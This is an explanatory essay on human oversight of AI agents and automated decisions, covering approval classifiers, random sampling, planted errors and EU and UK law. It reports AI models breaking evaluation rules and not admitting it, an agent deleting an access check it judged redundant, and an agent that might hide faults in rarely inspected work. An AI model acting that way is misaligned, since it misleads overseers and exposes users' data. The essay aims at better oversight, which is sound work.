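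The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption of the user. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked, so the new system interrupts people far less. It is unclear whether it protects them better, because Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate. A reviewer could interrupt rarely because it is accurate or because it misses most dangerous actions. The 4% also can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts only mistaken blocks and is calculated over a total that includes actions that never reached the classifier.

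### When the agent asks

An agent can also call in its overseer by stopping to ask a question. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, puts the rates for those tasks at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

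These questions come at a good time for the overseer, because the agent waits for her answer and she can see from the question which decision to think about. On complex work, an overseer who relies only on her own interruptions would miss the agent's questions, which are the more common occasion for stepping in.

But most of the questions have little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why it stopped:

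| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last of these is plainly a request for permission, though offering a choice between approaches or clarifying a vague request can also prevent a harmful mistake. If the same mix applied to the most complex tasks, Claude would ask for approval in about 1.8% of turns. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. As with interruptions, the number of questions doesn't measure how many harmful actions they prevented.

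Whether an agent asks a question also depends on how unsure it is. The shop's agent removed the check because it thought the check was a duplicate. If it was sure of that, it had no reason to ask. The escalation conditions that Baum and colleagues propose depend less on the agent's doubts, because they require it to ask however confident it is.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it did anything wrong is even less reliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on tests in which the AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each. All five sometimes broke a task's rules or took a shortcut the task wasn't meant to allow. When asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, so an overseer who relied on such admissions would miss more than half of the violations. The institute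 doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. TechRadar's columnist recommends checking an agent's account of itself against records the agent can't alter, such as the logs of the systems it used. For the shop, that would mean a log on the database server of who opened customers' addresses.

### When people stop checking the alarm

An alarm that works well gives people a reason to stop looking for themselves, as the engine routine did in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. The same could happen with auto mode. Once the classifier has blocked several alarming commands over a period of months, the programmer may assume that everything is in order whenever it blocks nothing. But the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder. Anthropic left those out because it expected her to be able to review them, and she would be relying on the classifier to catch any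 problems in them. A notice at the end of each session that listed what had gone unchecked would at least correct her impression.

The quality of the alarm may also change without her knowing. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Automatic monitors depend on this as much as human overseers do. In December 2026, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the models the institute tests before release. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

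A check that looks only at actions, as Anthropic's classifier does, should be less affected than one that relies on reading a model's reasoning. But a miss rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. The programmer would have trouble noticing a rise in the miss rate, because she would see fewer alarms, which could also mean that the agent was behaving better.

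## Can checking a sample replace checking everything?

If an alarm starts missing more problems, the programmer can find out by reading some of the actions it let through. This partial review falls between continuous review and waiting for an alarm, because she reads a share of the agent's work even if nothing has flagged it.

### How often to look

When Moray and Inagaki objected to the complacency experiments, they assumed that there is a best rate of looking. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) took a candidate for that rate from communications engineering. Any fluctuating reading is a mixture of slower and faster waves, and the frequency of the fastest is called the signal's bandwidth. If the bandwidth is W cycles a second, an observer must take at least 2W readings a second to reconstruct the curve. Suppose the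 load on the shop's server never rises and falls faster than once every two hours. The programmer needs at least one reading an hour. With one every two hours, she might catch the load at the same point in each cycle and conclude that it never changed.

John Senders first tested the rule on five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, slightly more than the rule requires. In later experiments with six dials, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W, so people looked at the fast dials too seldom and at the slow ones more than necessary. According to Moray, beginners may look at the dials in order, and people come close to the rule only after long practice.

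Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students divided their looks among the dials much as Senders's participants had, but pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. They looked at the slowest dial roughly three times as often as the rule requires, but caught only 31% of its crossings, the lowest rate for any dial. One reason may be that fast movement drew people's eyes, and the slowest pointer never moved fast. Another is that following the rule gives someone enough readings to reconstruct the curve afterwards, but a person who looks every five seconds will usually be looking elsewhere when a crossing happens.

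Senders and colleagues acknowledged that most people who monitor equipment only check that a signal is within limits, rather than trying to reconstruct it. They look again when the chance that it has strayed becomes too high. The students in the replication behaved somewhat like this. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away.

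The programmer has no such pointer to watch. Moray observes that the processes people supervise mostly change slowly, and that their present state is a reasonable guide to the near future. An agent's errors can be less predictable. The programmer could find changes 136 and 138 flawless and still not know whether 137 is. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent may invent a tool that doesn't exist or use a real one with the wrong settings, and that either error then affects later steps of its plan. When errors occur without warning in a series of separate actions, following Senders's rule means checking every action.

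Some effects of an agent's work last long enough for periodic checks to find them. The access check stays missing until somebody restores it. If the shop tested every evening whether a stranger's account could open customers' addresses, it would discover the problem within a day, even if nobody had read change 137. That might be too late to stop someone copying the addresses, but it is much better than never finding out.

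### What random checks can show

Random checks can also measure how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose the programmer picks 300 changes at random over several weeks and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a share *p* of all changes is faulty, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. After *n* clean checks, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. So it takes about 3,000 clean checks to show that fewer than one change in 1,000 is faulty.

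An error rate of 1% would still mean two faulty changes in an average afternoon of 200. An agent that got one change in 200 wrong would pass all 300 checks about 22% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the programmer recognizes every fault she sees. If she recognizes 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If she recognizes only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, it rises to about 7%. She also has to start counting again after each update to the agent, because her earlier checks were of a different version.

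Sampling is much better at finding a fault that keeps coming back than one that happens once. If she checks a share *s* of actions and recognizes a share *r* of the faults she sees, her chance of catching a fault that occurs *k* times is

1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*.

If a reviewer checks 5% of actions and recognizes 80% of the faults in them, she has a 4% chance of catching a fault that occurs once. If the fault occurs 20 times, her chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%.

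| Share of actions checked | Fault occurs once | Fault occurs 5 times | Fault occurs 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 18% | 56% |
| 20% | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 50% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 100% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

The figures for recurring faults are somewhat optimistic because they are based on her having a fresh chance of recognizing the fault each time she sees it. She may instead always recognize some kinds of fault and never others. If she never recognizes one kind in five, her chance of catching a fault that recurs 20 times drops from 56% to 51%, and it cannot exceed 80% however often the fault recurs.

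Sampling is therefore a good way to learn how reliable an agent is and to find recurring faults that do little harm each time. If she has a 4% chance of catching each occurrence, a fault would happen 25 times on average before she caught it. That is tolerable for a badly formatted invoice, but one deletion of the customer database could ruin the shop.

The programmer should draw the sample at random after the agent has finished. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict which work its overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine problematic behavior to that work. If the programmer always read the first ten changes of the afternoon, an agent could learn to be careful with only those.

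### Checking more where more is at stake

The programmer can protect herself better against a single disaster by reviewing every action that is irreversible or could do great damage, and sampling the rest. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers specify what an agent may not do without approval, and require explicit verification before it takes a consequential step, perhaps by giving the user several options. They don't measure how well this works, but rough arithmetic is encouraging.

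Suppose 4 of the afternoon's 200 actions are high-stakes. The programmer evaluates all four before they take effect, plus 5% of the other 196, or about ten. At 10.8 minutes each, the 14 evaluations take about two and a half hours, compared with three hours and twenty minutes to approve every action. If she recognizes 80% of the faults in the actions she evaluates, she catches 80% of those in the high-stakes group.

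How many dangerous actions she catches then depends on how accurately they are sorted. A dangerous action sorted into the ordinary group has a 4% chance of being caught instead of 80%. If one dangerous action in ten is in the wrong group, she catches 72% of them overall, and if half are, she catches 42%. Change 137 could easily end up in the ordinary group because it is reversible. Letting the agent do the sorting wouldn't help, since it treated the check as a duplicate and would probably label its removal as routine.

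The shop could sort changes by what the code controls rather than by what each change appears to do. If every edit to code that handles logins or customer data counted as high-stakes, change 137 would get a full review, but so would many harmless edits. The programmer could also check a larger share of the actions whose stakes are unclear, say half. Each time she reads an ordinary action, she can ask whether it belonged in that group. If all of the first 300 did, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% were misplaced. With 196 ordinary actions an afternoon, that could still mean nearly two such mistakes each afternoon.

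### Planting errors

An 80% recognition rate is optimistic for someone who seldom sees a fault, and she will see fewer as the agent improves. Employers can counter this by planting errors for reviewers to find. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that this typically happens to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

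Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets help people find real ones, but mainly real ones that look similar. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in displays that contained a T 10% of the time. About half also got 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all containing a T. The others got 50 extra displays in a single block, half of them containing a T. Both groups received feedback on the extra displays, and both found more of the real Ts than they did without those displays. False alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Eye tracking showed that the extra displays drew people's attention to shapes like the planted letter but didn't make them inspect more of each display.

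Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an earlier experiment in which people searched for a gun that appeared in 1% of images. Adding a water bottle as a second target in 44% of images didn't help them find the gun. Similarly, if the shop plants only missing access checks, its programmer may get better at noticing those but no better at noticing a refund sent to the wrong customer.

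Planted errors may also make people readier to object without making them better judges. Chen and Howe asked whether one reader who saw many planted tumors could outperform the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram in Australia, for the same total effort. Volunteers searched images for simulated tumors, and planting extra ones raised the share of images with a tumor from 4% to 44%. The volunteers then found more of the tumors that weren't planted but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with tumors from those without. Each of the two experiments had only 14 first readers, so either could have missed a modest improvement.

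Professional screeners may gain more from planted targets. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, showed that trained screeners also miss rare targets. Chen and Howe report that a burst of frequent targets made these screeners both more willing to report threats and better at distinguishing them from harmless items. But the effect wears off within a few dozen images, which is a reason to spread planted targets through the working day.

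*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, explains that people use such bursts to estimate how common targets are. It also describes an experiment in which researchers falsely told people they had missed some targets, to encourage them to report more. An employer who tried this would risk losing the reviewers' trust. Chen and Howe, by contrast, told their volunteers about the planted images in advance.

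### What the scores are worth

Planted errors also measure how much reviewers catch, which approval rates can't. Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will catch.

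The scores are also noisy unless each screener sees many planted images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a score reliable enough for a first indication. They recommend a stricter standard for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining. To reach the ideal level of reliability, each screener would have needed to see between 357 and 728 planted images in six months, and no screener saw enough in the last six months of the study.

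Someone who evaluates a few changes carefully will see far fewer planted tests than a baggage screener. If 3% of the 14 changes the programmer evaluates each afternoon contained a planted error, she would need about 240 afternoons to see 100 of them. A company could pool the results of a whole team, which would show whether its reviewers catch most errors but not which reviewers need help. It could also plant errors more often, though each one would take about ten minutes of skilled work. Either way, it would have to make sure that no planted error reached customers.

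Planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A company may introduce them to find out when reviewers need a break and later use the results to decide whom to promote. European rules already require extra training for airport screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalize staff for their scores. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A reviewer who is paid to find planted errors has good reason to learn how to recognize them.

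Screeners sometimes recognize a planted image because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much this matters by having 83 screeners search images from a real airport. About one planted image in six looked wrong, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The odd angles made threats easier to find, but the researchers calculated that without them the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A bigger problem was that many of the planted threats were in nearly empty bags. When the researchers excluded those bags, detection fell by about ten percentage points.

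Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted items that are used repeatedly. Screeners' scores rose over the four years of data from Buser and colleagues, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. A company that planted the same few defects in its code would have the same problem, probably sooner, because programmers talk to each other about strange bugs.

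### Ten minutes of manual work

Briefly giving people back the automated task can also restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions while an automatic routine monitored the engine. Everyone was poor at noticing the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. Then one group monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes before the routine resumed control. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring badly took over. Afterwards, both groups noticed significantly more of the routine's failures than before.

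Ten minutes of manual work is about 4% of the programmer's afternoon, so even a modest improvement might justify it. The practice sessions discussed earlier are meant to preserve skills over months, but the benefit here appeared within the same experiment, too soon for anyone to have regained a lost skill. More likely, the ten minutes renewed people's attention to the gauges or reminded them what a malfunction looked like.

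The second group's arrangement interrupts only the people who need it, but it requires a running measure of how well each person is monitoring. Planted errors could provide one, though with only a few a day it would be very rough. The manual task would also have to give people practice at what they must do when the routine fails. In the experiment, that was looking for malfunctions. For the programmer, the closest equivalent is to spend ten minutes searching the agent's latest changes for faults without tests or a scanner. Writing new code instead would give her less practice at noticing that a check has disappeared.

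## What do laws and regulators require?

European law leaves the shop fairly free to choose how it oversees a coding agent. But the shop must protect its customers' addresses, and it is responsible for a leak whether or not anyone approved change 137. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly warned in October 2026 that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

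The rules are stricter when software makes decisions about people. Suppose the shop also buys an AI system that sorts job applications and rejects most of them, and a recruiter oversees it. The EU's AI Act will mainly require that she be able to monitor the system and intervene, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually requires her to take a real part in each rejection.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

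Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in recruitment, education, policing and several other listed areas, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the recruiter must be able to:

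- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires the recruiter to examine every rejection. The word "reverse" implies that some outputs will already have taken effect. But a stop button alone would not be enough, because she must also be able to monitor and understand the system. How closely she must monitor it depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

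Article 14 requires people to check each output only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%, but the second person adds nothing if the same lookalikes fool both. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match there can lead to someone being detained.

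Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change what people do. Volvo's test drivers crashed about as often even after they were told in training that the car would not brake for some obstacles. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty will be hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the recruiter's employer decides how many applications she handles in a day.

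As the deployer, the shop has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate a problem like the made-up police tip that nobody detected for 72 days.

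Article 26 doesn't require the shop to review each output either. The shop may organize its staff as it likes, as long as it carries out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. If the provider's instructions require a person to confirm every rejection, the recruiter must do so. Otherwise she may be able to check a sample and respond to alerts. The provider, which wants to sell the system, therefore has a large influence on how much its customers must review.

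### Postponed rules and unfinished guidance

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for the listed areas, including recruitment, were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them through an amendment that Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed areas and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

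Companies also have little official guidance on what Article 14 will mean in practice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves their requirements to later guidelines. Companies that follow officially recognized technical standards will be presumed to comply, but most of those standards were still in preparation in May, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

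The most practical official advice is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions. It includes many of the measures discussed in earlier sections. It recommends that overseers have the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, have a maximum workload for each shift, and do no other tasks while overseeing. It also recommends that institutions plant anomalies and record how accurately and quickly people respond, test how well people decide without the system, and audit a fixed share of past decisions, such as 10%.

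The checklist is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. Some of its advice is expensive to follow, particularly keeping overseers free of other tasks. An audit of 10% of decisions would easily miss a fault that occurs only once.

### When a person must take part in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

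Article 22 therefore still covers the shop's rejections even if the recruiter has a stop button. If the system rejects an applicant while she is doing something else, it has made that decision alone, although she could have stopped it at any time.

Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer in name only. It doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so a company that can point to a reviewer may escape the restriction. Data protection regulators therefore have to tell real reviewers from nominal ones. Companies can't escape the AI Act in the same way. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

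The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a token review was not enough. The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Data Protection Report (2019) describes guidance under which decisions may also count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

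The second half of that test is essential because, as with permission prompts, a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. The recruiter's notes on individual applicants and her results on planted errors would help show whether she had assessed the applicants. Her workload matters too, because if she confirms 400 rejections in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a résumé and compare it with the job.

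Formal authority to override a system can also be hard to use in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups to decide how much support they received. Employment advisers could officially override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS recommends that organizations treat a system as if it operated autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

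In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank employee signs the final refusal.

### The UK's change of approach

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The test still applies to each particular decision, but Rijo explains that companies may now let software alone make significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where they use especially sensitive data, such as health information. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them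 contest it and obtain human intervention.

The ICO, as quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms for congressional oversight, the UK now relies more on fire alarms and less on police patrols, with rejected applicants expected to raise the alarm. Applicants have a strong motive to complain, but they seldom know how the system treated anyone else, so they may not recognize an unfair rejection.

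People also can't complain about an automated decision if they don't know that software made it. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under the GDPR because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber had not adequately told drivers that these decisions were automated, which kept them from contesting the decisions effectively. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) adds that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it had ended the practices by 2022. Uber has appealed. The regulator found that no human took part in the decisions, so the case doesn't show how much human review would have been enough.

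British employers lack settled rules on that point. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was a consultation draft, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that a statutory code was not expected to take effect before 2027. In its impact assessment of the draft, the ICO (2026) acknowledged evidence that organizations implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

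### Trading and driving

Regulators of financial markets and cars have had to be more specific, because people can't review every order a trading program sends or every movement a car makes.

Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a *kill functionality*, a way to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and the firm's risk-control staff must also monitor the trading in real time while the firm is sending orders, and the firm's systems must generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Software also checks orders against limits on price, value and volume before they leave the firm.

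In the earlier example, a faulty program lost the firm $5,000 a second, or $200,000 before the overseer stopped it. If an alert had reached her after five seconds and she had taken 10 more to act, the loss would have been $75,000. However, the kill functionality cancels only unexecuted orders, so the firm still owns whatever the program has already bought.

Regulators of automated driving distinguish between drivers who must watch and drivers who only need to be ready. UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the car must check that the driver is engaged and warn them if not. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The car must check that the driver is available and request a takeover when it needs one. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, normally waiting at least ten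 seconds after the request before it starts to do so. Ten seconds is adequate for drivers, according to one of the reviews of takeover studies mentioned earlier.

The Level 3 rule also covers cases where the driver never responds, but Article 14 has no equivalent provision for overseers. A job-screening system could apply the same principle by holding all rejections if nobody answers its request for help within a day. The trading and driving rules set time limits that an inspector can check, while Article 14 requires "effective" oversight and leaves specific limits to providers and future standards.

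### Do oversight rules give false assurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, he found, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case, and the agency should need democratic approval before adopting the system.

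Later evidence mostly supports his first point. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending in which 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that governance frameworks for AI agents list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

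The best reply to Green is that people who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes, so an agency that must wait years for evidence about oversight may keep using a worse process in the meantime. Evidence from one office may also not apply to another with different staff and workload. Green is a university researcher with no AI product to sell, but he was already a critic of governments' use of algorithms, and his proposal puts the burden of proof on those who want to use them.

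Some of the evidence he asks for could be fairly easy to collect. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a company's overseers catch more than 80% of harmful outputs, the overseers could show this by catching 14 out of 14 planted errors, because people who caught only 80% would manage that about 4% of the time. If they missed one, they would need to catch 21 out of 22. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and the company would have to repeat the test when the system or the workload changed, but a test of this size would take days or weeks.

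### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic argues that it is too early to prescribe how people should interact with agents, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. A later experiment, in which testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, strengthens its case against mandatory approvals. If a law required people to answer 200 approval prompts in an afternoon, they would probably click through them with little scrutiny.

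Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it sells agents, and customers get more work out of an agent that rarely stops for permission. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic concedes that agents act with less human oversight and so have more room to misread what users want. Its interest does not make the argument wrong, and it published several facts that weaken its own case. For example, it estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its API, but warned that its method tended to overestimate human involvement.

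A better objection to Anthropic's position is that its preferred standard is hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether a company's software asks for approval, but to check whether people can intervene effectively, the inspector needs to know how many harmful actions they stop. Anthropic has not published that figure for its own users. Regulators who took this standard seriously would have to demand much the same evidence as Green does. Green and Anthropic would then disagree mainly about timing, since Green wants the evidence before anyone uses the system, while Anthropic recommends monitoring agents after release.

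Anthropic's argument is also about safety, which is only one reason to involve a person. Article 22 exists partly so that someone is answerable for a decision that changes another person's life. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a human to have considered her application, even if the software makes fewer mistakes. That is a good reason to require a person's judgment on each rejection, but not on each edit to a file. It doesn't justify a token review. On the account by Sterz and colleagues, a recruiter who knows too little to judge an application isn't morally responsible for the result, so the applicant still has nobody who can answer for it, even if the recruiter signs off.

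The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox suggests that the law should require a demonstrated ability to override a system rather than just the presence of a reviewer. Regulators could apply that requirement to both continuous review and intervention. A recruiter who confirms each rejection would have to show that she catches unfair ones, and one who waits for alerts would have to show that she responds correctly and in time. A company could train people for the test and then double their workload afterwards, so an inspector would also need to see results from ordinary working days.
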